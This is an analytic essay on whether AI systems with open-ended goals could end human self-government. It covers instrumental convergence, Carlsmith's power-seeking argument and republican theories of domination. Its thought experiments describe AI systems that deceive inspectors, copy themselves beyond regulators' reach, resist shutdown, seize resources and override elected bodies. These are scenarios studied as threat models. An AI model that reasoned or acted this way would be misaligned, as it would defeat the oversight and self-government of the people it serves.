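# The argument that open-ended, resource-seeking AI goals are incompatible with human self-government

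## The argument and the ideas it uses

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have long argued that a capable AI system with almost any goal would seek resources and resist interference. A political version of the argument starts from open-ended goals, which have no limit in amount, time or place at which they count as fully achieved. A capable system with such a goal has reason to keep gathering resources and removing constraints, including the ways people make decisions together, such as elections, parliaments, courts and regulators. The argument concludes that people could not go on governing themselves alongside such a system. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith supplied most of the argument's parts between 2008 and 2021, though none of them put the conclusion in quite these terms.

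### From a goal to a conflict

Suppose a company gives an AI system a single task, to calculate as many decimal places of pi as possible. The system runs in a data centre that draws a tenth of its region's electricity. More processors and more power would let it calculate more digits, so it has reason to get both. It sells computing services, buys machines with the proceeds and signs contracts for more electricity. After a few years the nearby towns run short, and the region's elected assembly debates a cap that would let the data centre keep the power it has but take no more.

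The assembly doesn't object to computing pi, but a cap means fewer digits than no cap, and the same assembly could vote next year to halve the supply, shut the system down or set it to more useful work. Each of those votes would also mean fewer digits, and the number of digits is the only measure the system applies. It therefore has reason to make sure that the votes fail or have no effect. It might manage this by lobbying, by deceiving the inspectors, or by running copies of itself in places that the assembly's orders don't reach.

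This story treats the system as an agent. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript, defined an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, however it was built. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, wrote that an agent makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a later version of the report, gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of such a system and a thermostat as an example of one that doesn't qualify. Unlike the pi system, AlphaGo models only the board, so it cannot work out what would follow if someone gave it more computers or tried to turn it off.

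An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake, in this case digits of pi. Its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help it achieve that goal, such as electricity, processors, money and its own continued operation, since it must keep running to calculate more digits. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent can have reason to protect its survival without valuing survival in itself. It can have reason to seek money in the same way. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a system whose goal is to prove theorems, and which could use money to pay for research assistants or for computers to search for proofs.

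Agents rarely know for certain how a plan will turn out, so their choices are usually described with expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own measure. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the system gets one unit of utility for every trillion digits of pi it calculates, and gives no weight to the assembly or the people who elected it. If it obeys the cap, it will get 10 units for certain. If it evades the cap, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting away with it and getting 100 units, and a 40 per cent chance that the assembly finds out and shuts it down after 2. Evasion is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 2, or 60.8 units, against 10 for obedience, so an agent that maximises expected utility evades the cap.

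### Where the argument comes from

Omohundro (2008) began *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot, and argued that even this machine would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Omohundro (2013) expanded the example in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot's utility depends only on winning as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it acquires the instrumental goal of staying plugged in. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it acquires the further goal of stopping the roboticist permanently, and its utility function includes no penalty for murder. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks.

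Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and held that they operate unless something explicitly counteracts them. To counteract them, he advised writing cooperative goals into AI systems and surrounding the systems with laws and enforcement. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his website, states the drives as conditionals: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. The "should" is advice about how to achieve a goal that is taken as given.

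Omohundro also gave a reason to expect AI systems to weigh outcomes in this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can suffer losses of this kind. He expected a system that could rewrite itself to find and remove such inconsistencies, at least where doing so took few resources.

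Bostrom generalised the chess robot example into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many different final goals and in many different situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. The thesis is appealing because someone who knows almost nothing about a system's final goals may still be able to predict that it will want computers. Bostrom listed five convergent values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

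He paired this with a second thesis, orthogonality, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, greater intelligence would not guarantee kinder aims. At the end of his paper, he wrote that the pi calculator might promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to get digits, and destroy people as soon as it expected that to produce more. He added in a footnote that human beings might be threats to it and are certainly physical resources.

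Carlsmith built the whole route from laboratory to catastrophe, as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, that plan in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
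3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
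6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which is to say that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation.

Each claim is conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can give each a probability and multiply them to get an overall estimate. Carlsmith gave the first claim 65 per cent, the second 80 per cent and the third 40 per cent, so the product of the first three alone is about 21 per cent. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

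Besides giving numbers, Carlsmith's report made the argument less dependent on expected utility. The argument requires systems that plan, but they don't have to maximise anything. The report also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false of the systems people build. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that manages an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies one town when its designers meant it to supply two. Its objectives are faulty and it may do real harm, but it doesn't hack into more computers or fight off the engineers. A system that did would be a different kind of problem from a reactor meltdown, because it would actively resist people's efforts to fix it.

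### The four premises

The argument about self-government depends only on the middle steps of Carlsmith's argument. It assumes that a certain kind of AI system exists, and the question is whether people could still run their affairs. Its simplest version has four premises.

1. Goal premise: The AI system pursues an open-ended goal, and nothing else it values outweighs that goal.
2. Resource premise: More resources and fewer constraints keep adding substantially to the achievement of that goal.
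3. Obstacle premise: Human collective decision-making withholds resources from the AI system or threatens its goal.
4. Advantage premise: The AI system can remove or neutralise that obstacle, and expects to gain more by doing so than by any agreement.

Conclusion: The AI system will remove or neutralise human collective decision-making, and people will no longer govern themselves.

The inference assumes that the system is an agent and therefore does what it expects will best serve its values. It also doesn't define "govern themselves" precisely. The phrase could describe a town that runs its own schools or a species that steers its own future, which are different kinds of self-government.

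The argument needs several premises, not just Bostrom's thesis, because it depends on distinct claims that are often treated as one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue power, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The second half of the goal premise rules out competing values like these if they are strong enough to hold the system back.

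The obstacle premise also has two parts, which match the two sources of conflict in the survey by Bales and colleagues. AI systems might seize resources that people rely on, as in the example of the electricity cap, and they might disempower people to prevent interference, as in the example of the shutdown threat.

With the pi system's numbers it is easy to see what each premise contributes. Evasion was worth 60.8 units and obedience 10.

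The goal premise fails if the system also counts overriding an elected assembly as a loss of 100 units. Evasion is then worth minus 39.2, and the system obeys. The resource premise fails if extra machines add so little that successful evasion yields 11 units instead of 100, which makes evasion worth 7.4. The obstacle premise fails if the assembly never considers a cap or a shutdown and approves everything requested for the data centre, because there is then nothing to evade. The advantage premise can fail in two ways. The chance of success could be 5 per cent, which makes evasion worth only 6.9 units. Or the chance could remain 60 per cent, but the assembly could offer more electricity in return for inspections, a bargain worth a guaranteed 70 units. In each case the other three premises can still hold, and the system leaves the assembly alone.

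All four must also be true of one system. Imagine a region with two AI systems. One has the open-ended pi goal but runs on a single laptop. The other controls the power grid and could defy the assembly tomorrow, but its goal is to balance today's supply and demand, and it has no stake in anything after midnight. Somebody surveying the region could truthfully report that it contains an AI system with an open-ended goal and an AI system able to override the government. Nothing follows about self-government, since neither system has both the reason and the means. (The two might cooperate, but then the premises would have to hold of the pair.)

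Timing matters for the same reason. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A weak system cannot gain power over people, and a very strong one may have little reason to, because people no longer threaten it and it can do their work better itself. Only a system between these extremes has both the ability and these motives, and Bales leaves open whether the zone exists. Competition for land or energy is a separate motive that could persist in systems too strong for the zone. Still, a system might satisfy the obstacle premise this year and the advantage premise ten years later without ever satisfying both at once.

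The premises are related, so it would be a mistake to estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results. Someone who gave each of the four premises 80 per cent would get about 41 per cent for all of them together, but the growth in capability that makes the advantage premise more likely may make part of the obstacle premise less likely. Carlsmith avoids this mistake by asking how likely each step is given the earlier ones, and this method works equally well for the shorter argument.

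### Extinction and suffering

The conclusion is about who makes decisions, not whether people die or their lives get worse. This is easy to miss because, in the best-known examples, Omohundro's robot turns to killing the person who would unplug it and Bostrom's pi calculator considers destroying the human species. An AI system could make an assembly powerless without killing anyone, by making itself impossible to switch off and then ignoring the assembly's votes.

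Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and distinguishes it from extinction. Disenfranchisement would remove one safeguard against extinction, which is that many of the people who now make decisions care whether humanity survives. Extinction would almost certainly end human influence, although Bales allows for the unusual case in which AI systems carry out a plan that people left behind. But people could be disenfranchised and still survive, so the argument would need a further premise to get from the loss of self-government to extinction. For instance, it could add that killing people is the easiest way to stop them from interfering, or that the system's projects would use up what people need to live.

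Losing self-government would not necessarily bring suffering. Bales observes that an AI system might get the human labour it wanted by paying wages, and might protect itself by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Daily life could then be comfortable. Carlsmith likewise treats disempowerment and catastrophe as separate steps, and grants that someone who expected AI systems to create a good future could accept the fifth step, disempowerment, and reject the sixth, catastrophe. The report does not claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI systems, and says that sharing power with them may eventually be right, provided that people choose it knowingly and are not forced into it. Self-government does not prevent suffering either, since assemblies have voted for wars and famines have happened under governments that people chose.

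## What human self-government requires

A people can govern itself in one sense and not in another. The parliament of the Isle of Man sets the island's taxes and runs its schools, while the British government handles its defence. The parliament in London keeps the legal power to make laws for the island, though by custom it leaves domestic matters alone. So the Manx run their own affairs, have very little influence over the rest of the world, and run those affairs partly because a stronger party chooses not to interfere. An AI system could leave humanity in a similar position. Whether that would end self-government depends on which kind is at issue:

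- Local self-government: people run their own affairs within some limited domain, whoever shapes the rest of the world.
- Civilisation-wide self-government: human decisions in fact shape the course of civilisation.
- Secure self-government: human decisions take effect, and no other party could override them at will.

Civilisation-wide self-government needn't be democratic. Bales, who calls its loss "disenfranchisement", counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. In this sense, the species governs itself regardless of how its members divide power.

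### Three cases

Suppose an AI system leaves Earth to its inhabitants and uses the rest of the solar system, mining the asteroids and covering the other planets with machines. Bales describes a larger version, in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the Milky Way. People on Earth would still have parliaments and budgets, so they would keep local self-government, but they would lose self-government at the level of the whole civilisation, because nearly everything it did would happen elsewhere. Bales grants that some would deny that this is disempowerment, since people could still build a flourishing society.

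Whether people's hold on Earth is secure depends on why the AI system stays away. If it stays away out of a minimal concern for human beings, people would keep Earth only as long as that concern lasted. Or people might have weapons that would survive a first attack, so that the system would lose more than it gained by taking Earth. It could not then override them at will, and they would have secure self-government over one planet.

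Suppose the AI system that calculates digits of pi has won its dispute with the regional assembly. Elections continue, and the assembly still sets school budgets and mends the roads, but its vote to cap the data centre's electricity has no effect. People govern themselves only in matters the system leaves alone, and the range of those matters depends on its goal. If the goal were only to keep one building running, voters would still decide nearly everything. A system with the goal of always calculating more digits has a stake in every power station and chip factory, and in any research that might produce a rival. People who have no say over those things have little influence on the course of civilisation. Even their votes on schools are insecure, because they take effect only while the system has no reason to stop them.

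Finally, a benevolent AI system might do whatever people vote for, from bus timetables to the settlement of Mars. If it could start overruling votes tomorrow and nobody could stop it, people would have local and civilisation-wide self-government, but that self-government would not be secure.

| Case | Local | Civilisation-wide | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep Earth and an AI system uses the rest of the solar system | Yes | No | Only if people could make taking Earth too costly |
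| Elections continue but change nothing the AI system cares about | Yes, on matters it ignores | No, if it cares about much | No |
| A benevolent AI system does what people vote for but could stop | Yes | Yes | No |

Security and scope are therefore separate. People on a well-armed Earth are secure but have no say in most of what civilisation does. An obedient AI system gives people a say in everything civilisation does, but it doesn't make them secure.

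The benevolent system might obey every vote after years of influencing what the voters want, which also makes it less clear what it means for human decisions to shape events. Bales does not class this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. If the system's influence led to the vote's result, obeying that result does less to show that human decisions shape events.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

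Besides disenfranchisement, Bales lists two kinds of disempowerment, domination and incapacitation. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who picks the team and sets the training doesn't dominate the players, because they consent to the coach's power and it is used for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, with food and shelter, friends and something worth doing.

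Disenfranchisement is the loss of civilisation-wide self-government, and domination corresponds to the loss of secure self-government, as long as domination includes power that nobody uses. Bales distinguishes this potential domination from active domination and discusses it only briefly, because the case for expecting it seems fairly clear. Very capable AI systems that ran the armed forces and the economy could plausibly control people if they wanted to. The exception would be a world in which AI systems that care about people build institutions to restrain the ones that don't.

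Incapacitation is only loosely related to the loss of local self-government, because it happens to individuals, while self-government belongs to groups. An AI system could abolish every town council and still leave the townspeople prosperous and sociable, and a council can keep meeting during a famine. The two losses coincide only in the extreme case where people have so little left that there is nothing to govern.

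These losses also have different causes. Bales argues that incapacitation and disenfranchisement become likely mainly if AI systems have long-term, large-scale goals, though many systems with small goals might together have the same effect. Potential domination requires only that the systems be capable enough.

### Power that stays unused

The idea that unused power can take away freedom comes from the republican tradition in political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) contrasts it with the views of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. For Hobbes, a choice is unfree only if something prevents the option the person prefers. Berlin objected to this kind of view because it implies that a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. He compared options to doors and held that all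 of them must be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit replies that even if every door is open, a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of them at will, so people can go through only with the doorkeeper's permission.

In a definition from 1997, Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
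2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

On this account, interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains the change with one of Pettit's examples. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. When she refuses him the key that evening, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she is acting on his terms. A slave with a kind master is dominated even though nobody interferes with him, because he depends on the master staying kind.

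A government has to interfere with people, since it taxes them and punishes crimes. To tell whether it also dominates them, Pettit asks whether they can "more or less effectively contest the decision" when it does not answer to their interests or ideas. This requires courts, a free press, elections and the freedom to protest, all of which must be able to change what the government does. His second test is whether people who lose a vote can put their defeat down to tough luck, with no reason to see a hostile will behind it. The benevolent AI system passes this second test as long as it obeys voters, because the losers have lost to other voters. It fails the first because, if it stopped obeying, even the whole electorate would have no effective way to contest its decisions.

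### The friendly master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reportedly said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers have concluded that such computers must be made friendly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's definition to a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human beings in almost every kind of thinking. Sparrow concludes that its friendliness would not make people free, just as a kind owner does not make a pet free.

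Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence that interfered only when this was in people's interests would still be a dictator. Sparrow sees more merit in the idea that the system could consult people and carry out their decisions, as an executive does for a legislature, but argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason": a government must listen to reasons, and it must lose its power if it fails to convince the citizens, who can in the end overthrow it. The literature on superintelligence assumes that people could not overthrow such a system, so even if it listened to their reasons, they could not remove it if it failed to convince them.

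A designer might guarantee that the system will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow grants that this case strains republican ideas about freedom, but holds that the guarantee is not enough. People are still subject to the system's will if it could harm them should it ever want to. For them to be free, it would have to be *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, or that the resulting system would be a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

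Pettit's theory is more permissive here than Sparrow's use of it suggests. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that a check inside the powerful party's own mind can protect others if it disables that party, as a phobia does. A person whose phobia of heights makes them unable to climb a ladder is still an agent. A superintelligence that was similarly unable to override a vote might therefore leave people's self-government secure. The system would have to be unable to remove this limit, and nobody knows how to build such a limit into a mind that can redesign itself.

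The more familiar remedy is a human veto, people's standing ability to stop, change or replace the system. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint about human override, notes that a veto people can use at any time and for any reason is itself arbitrary power over the AI system. If the system were the kind of being whose freedom mattered, Pettit's principle would count against the veto too. Sparrow makes a similar point, finding a deep tension between an AI system's freedom and humanity's.

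### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) reconstructs Sparrow's argument that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. The argument is that people should want to be free, and therefore should not want anything to dominate them, as a friendly superintelligence would. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God and asks whether anything changes.

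Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, which is not tied to any particular religion. This God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. It could interfere in human choices, even if it never does. Its goodness doesn't remove the domination, because Sparrow holds that even a benevolent dictator dominates. God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove God from power if they disagreed. God cannot form an immoral desire, yet few people conclude that God is not an agent, so Sparrow's doubt about the agency of a hard-wired AI system also looks weak. Nor are people God's equals. It seems to follow that people should not want God to exist, and anyone who does want this, believer or not, must reject one of the premises.

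Sparrow has at least two possible answers. One is to accept that living under a divine master is bad too. Someone who thinks it is bad to live under a master has no obvious reason to make an exception for a divine one, and refusing to make that exception doesn't weaken the argument about AI.

The other response is that God's goodness is more reliable than any machine's. Pettit does not trust moral commitment as a check on power, because a person who believes that interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness or malice. A perfectly good being has neither, while an AI system trained to be friendly might well have some equivalent, and Sparrow could appeal to this difference. But the response is only partial, because a perfectly good God might still overrule people for their own benefit on a matter where they disagreed and had no control, and Pettit counts such paternalism as domination.

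Luck's own solution is to reject the premise that people should want to be free, if that means as free as possible. He imagines a future in which advanced technology has made people decadent, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxuries. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would allow the attack, while one that could would stop it. The second future seems better, even though people in it live under a master. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be under a master who interferes only when interference is right. He supports this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because children could not otherwise have proper care and intimacy.

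The comparison with parents is limited, as Luck acknowledges, since adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Parents' authority also ends when their children grow up, whereas nothing in the story ends the superintelligence's power. The story about the aliens is more persuasive, but in it an AI system overrides humanity's collective decision. Although the decision was monstrous and the system was probably right to step in, people did not govern themselves on that matter.

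Luck therefore gives a reason to think that losing secure self-government might be acceptable, but does not dispute Sparrow's claim that people would lose it. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI system's pets, and Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master, so they disagree mainly about how much the loss matters. The argument about open-ended goals concerns whether self-government would survive, so Sparrow's point still applies to it.

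### Whether anyone has secure self-government now

Simpson raises a different difficulty: people may have no such freedom to lose. In Pettit's theory, the state protects individuals from one another, and the people protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it. But people who can join together to resist a government can also join together to overpower any individual. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two can together. All three are kind, but the slave still does what he wants only with their joint permission. Everyone who lives among other people is in much the same position. So are elected assemblies, since enough soldiers acting together could shut down any parliament. If the mere possibility of being overridden is enough to remove this freedom, no elected body has ever had it, and a superintelligence would take nothing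 away.

Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that people who might team up do not yet have the ability to interfere. They describe a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together, but even if two wanted to, each would have to know that the other did, and they would need a shared plan for where and when to meet. Sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky in a healthy society, so most such pairs never form. Until one does, Lovett and Pettit say, nobody dominates her. They also accept that total protection is impossible, and they consider protection sufficient when people can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference.

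This answer seems good for neighbours and fairly good for soldiers, who also have to find one another and risk exposure. It doesn't help with a superintelligence, because a single system that already controls the power grid and the weapons has nobody to recruit, and copies of one system may agree on a plan much more easily than conspirators do. The answer does show that security comes in degrees. An AI system that could override an assembly only with great difficulty and at great risk would leave people about as secure as they are now.

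### Rulers whom nobody can follow

People cannot contest a decision unless they can tell that something is wrong with it. In the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026), who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, claims that theories of government have always taken this ability for granted. Rost argues that they assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

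Rost assembles six standards for judging an institution, including its legitimacy, its accountability and whether people can contest what it does. He first applies them to existing bodies, such as central banks. A central bank knows more about money than the legislators who oversee it, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials and replace them. These checks are independent, so a secretive bank may still have to answer questions, and its governor may still lose the job. Rost then applies the standards to an imaginary superintelligence with a limited mandate, which people have the formal power to suspend and must renew at intervals. He assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job, but it still fails four of the six standards for reasons built into the arrangement. The checks on it also fail together, because each depends on overseers being able to judge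 its work for themselves.

Rost distinguishes a system whose reasoning is hidden from one whose reasoning people couldn't understand even if they could inspect every step. Better tools might solve the first problem, but Rost thinks the second calls for new political theory.

One objection is that people often judge experts by results, as when a patient trusts a surgeon without understanding surgery. Rost replies that this requires a fair view of the results, and that a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it. He also considers the charge that his standards are circular, because they come from theories that require citizens to understand their rulers and he applies them to something that citizens by definition can't understand. He answers that the standards aren't rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is only partly convincing,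 because humans run all of those institutions, so the mixed results don't show whether the standards are fair to a nonhuman ruler. The objection doesn't defeat the narrower claim that the usual checks on power depend on people being able to judge how power is used.

That claim also weakens the verdict on the benevolent AI system that obeys every vote. Suppose the system offers voters two plans for the world's energy supply, and nobody can work out how the plans' effects would differ. The system carries out the plan people choose, but it is hard to say that people have shaped what happens.

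### Which premises each kind needs

Human self-government is no longer secure once an AI system can override human decisions at will, whatever the system's goals. This conclusion requires only the part of the main argument's advantage premise that says the system *can* remove or neutralise human collective decision-making. It doesn't require the part that says the system expects to gain from doing so, or the goal, resource or obstacle premises.

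The AI system that balances a region's power grid, for example, could defy the assembly but has no reason to, so it poses no threat to local or civilisation-wide self-government. In the secure sense, however, the region has already lost its self-government, because the assembly's decisions stand only as long as the system has no reason to overturn them.

This makes the secure version of the argument short, but it is no longer an argument about open-ended goals. It applies equally to a powerful system that has modest goals or loves humanity. Designers who accepted it would have to limit the system's power or give people a check that it could not defeat, because choosing better goals would not solve the problem. An open-ended goal gives a system a reason to seek power, so it may still explain how the system came to have so much, but it does not explain why that power is incompatible with secure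 self-government.

Civilisation-wide self-government depends heavily on the AI's goals. The benevolent system has as much power as any other, yet it leaves this kind of self-government intact, at least while voters understand what they are choosing. A system with an open-ended goal could end it even if every parliament stayed open. If the system spread through the solar system and left Earth alone, people might not be an obstacle to it, in which case the obstacle premise would be false. But their decisions would still govern a smaller and smaller share of what civilisation did. This version of the argument therefore rests mainly on the goal premise, the resource premise and the assumption that people could not stop or reverse the expansion.

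The local version needs all four premises in a demanding form. The AI system must have a reason to interfere even in the small domain left to people, either because the resources there are worth taking or because people might use them against it. Bales suggests that a system trying to achieve an unlimited goal as fully as possible might treat even minor human interference as a threat. It would then have some reason to control even a school board, because schools use electricity and teach people who might later vote against it. Whether that reason would outweigh the drawbacks of acting on it depends on how much the system still has to gain once it has almost everything else.

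## Which goals count as open-ended

The main argument begins with an AI system that has an open-ended goal. People who write about AI often call such goals "unbounded", but they also use that word for an agent that never settles for second best, or for one that will use any means. A system can have any one of these features without the others:

- No limit on the amount: a bakery's system counts every extra loaf as a gain, but only loaves baked in one kitchen before six this evening. It keeps to the hygiene rules and accepts the first plan that should yield at least 200.
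- No end date: a lighthouse system has the goal of keeping one lamp lit every night for ever. It accepts any lawful maintenance plan that is 99 per cent reliable.
- No limit of place: a coastguard system has the goal of warning every ship, wherever it is, about tonight's storm. One warning per ship is enough, nothing counts after midnight, and the system uses only its own radio, on any schedule that should reach nearly all of them.
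- Always the best option: a chess program plays whichever legal move gives it the best chance of winning the current game. The size of the win doesn't matter, and neither does anything that happens after the game or away from the board.
- No limits on means: a debt-collection system has the goal of recovering £50 from one customer in Leeds by Friday. It accepts any plan that will probably work, including burglary.

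Only amount, time and place affect whether a goal is open-ended. Always choosing the best option and accepting any means are ways of pursuing a goal, whatever its size. The system that calculates digits of pi has all five features, so it has reason to fight the regional assembly over almost anything. The lighthouse system's goal is also open-ended, because it has no end date, but it needs only a little electricity and an occasional new bulb. Unless the assembly voted to turn off the lamp, it could pass laws for centuries without giving the system a reason to interfere.

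An agent whose goal concerns only one place can still have reason to expand beyond it. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use the matter and energy of other star systems to build defences around the planet and to run computers that work out how best to use the planet's resources. He thinks this expansion might never stop, because with self-copying spacecraft, reaching each further star system would take very few resources.

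Caring less about the future doesn't give a goal an end date either. Suppose the pi system values each year's digits 10 per cent less than those of the year before. A digit calculated a century from now is then worth about 0.00003 as much as one calculated today. That low value doesn't rule out launching a spacecraft in a century to produce more digits, because the resources for the launch would also be used about then, and their value is reduced by roughly the same factor. If the launch would be worthwhile then, the system has reason to plan for it now.

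### A million paperclips

Even a limit on the amount may not make an agent stop. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines programmers who tell an AI system to make a million paperclips and then stop. When it has made them, a reasonable system still can't be completely sure that it counted correctly. Counting again slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded, so counting has higher expected utility than stopping. The system might go on to build more and more machinery for checking. Bostrom had made the same point in 2012 about a goal of only 32 paperclips, where he noted that it holds only if further checking doesn't take away anything else the agent values.

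Suppose the goal is worth 1 unit if exactly a million paperclips exist and nothing otherwise. After the first count, the total has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. Each recount, with any repairs, cuts the remaining chance of error by nine-tenths.

| Recount | Chance of error beforehand | Gain in expected utility | Worth a cost of 0.0001 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 100 | 0.009 | Yes |
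| Second | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| Third | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 | No |

If recounting uses nothing the system values, the system should continue for ever, because every recount gains something. If each recount uses electricity that the system values at 0.0001 units, it stops after two. If it valued that electricity at a millionth as much, it would do only six more. Recounting also could not justify a large risk, since all the recounts together are worth at most 0.01 units. If seizing a data centre to do the counting carried a 2 per cent chance that people would retaliate by melting down the paperclips, the seizure would make success less likely.

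These figures assume that each recount takes the same effort while the gain falls. Bostrom expects resources to become easier to obtain as technology improves, and if each recount took a tenth as much effort as the one before, the system would never stop. The measure of effort must also cover the right things. A system that counts only its own computing time could write a second program to do the recounting, and would then count only the time it spent writing that program.

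Designers might instead use a "good enough" threshold and have the system stop when it is at least 99.9 per cent sure of success, so that it recounts only once. This differs from stopping because going on has a drawback, although both lead the agent to do less than it could. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes a person who aims at the best but settles for less because the better option has some drawback from a person who turns the better option down because the good-enough one gives her what she really wants. For example, one person might stop looking for a flat because she is tired, and would look at more if somebody offered to drive her round. Another might stop because she has found the two bedrooms near the station that she wanted, and the same offer would make no difference to her. An AI system that stops recounting to save electricity is like the tired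 flat-hunter and would start again if electricity became free, whereas a system with a real threshold would not.

A forum post, *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, objects that a probability threshold still leaves the system with a reason to keep checking. If the goal is to have a million paperclips with 99.9 per cent probability, the system can never be certain that it has reached that probability, so it has reason to check that as well, and then to check the check. The objection holds if the threshold is part of the goal and the system still maximises its chance of achieving that goal. It doesn't apply if the threshold is a rule about when to stop, because the program then halts when its estimate reaches 99.9 per cent, without needing to be sure that the estimate is right.

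A more serious difficulty is that a threshold rules out plans that fall short of it but not plans that go far beyond it. One recount would make the system sure enough, but so would turning every factory on Earth into a counting machine, and the threshold gives no reason to prefer the recount. The system might even find that the easiest acceptable plan is to build a second system that maximises. Designers could tell it to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, which would favour the single recount. This would depend on how they measure resources, and a system that always minimises a measure will find any gaps in it.

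Bostrom allows for exceptions of this kind, saying that the system might stop if it had a special kind of motivation, or if its goal penalised plans with very wide effects on the world. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, readers proposed capping the energy, computing cycles or area that the system could use. One commenter suggested telling it to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world, and argued that a system that could not understand the second half of this instruction could not be trusted to understand the first. That is a fair point about understanding, but an agent can understand an instruction without having the goal of following it. The post gives the example of a system whose goal is to make people smile, which might know that people wanted to be happy and still paralyse their faces into a grin.

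An end date is a simpler remedy. If the system cares only whether a million paperclips exist at midnight tonight, nothing it does after midnight can affect whether it meets its goal. It still has reason to check the paperclips as thoroughly as it can before then, but most systems could not build much in a day.

### Broad and narrow goals

Bales combines several of these limits in a contrast between broadly and narrowly scoped goals, terms he takes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo and colleagues. Broadly scoped goals apply over long periods and at large scales. His example is a stock-trading system whose goal is to make money, where more is always better and there are no restrictions on when or how. A narrowly scoped goal for the same system might be to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a single trade.

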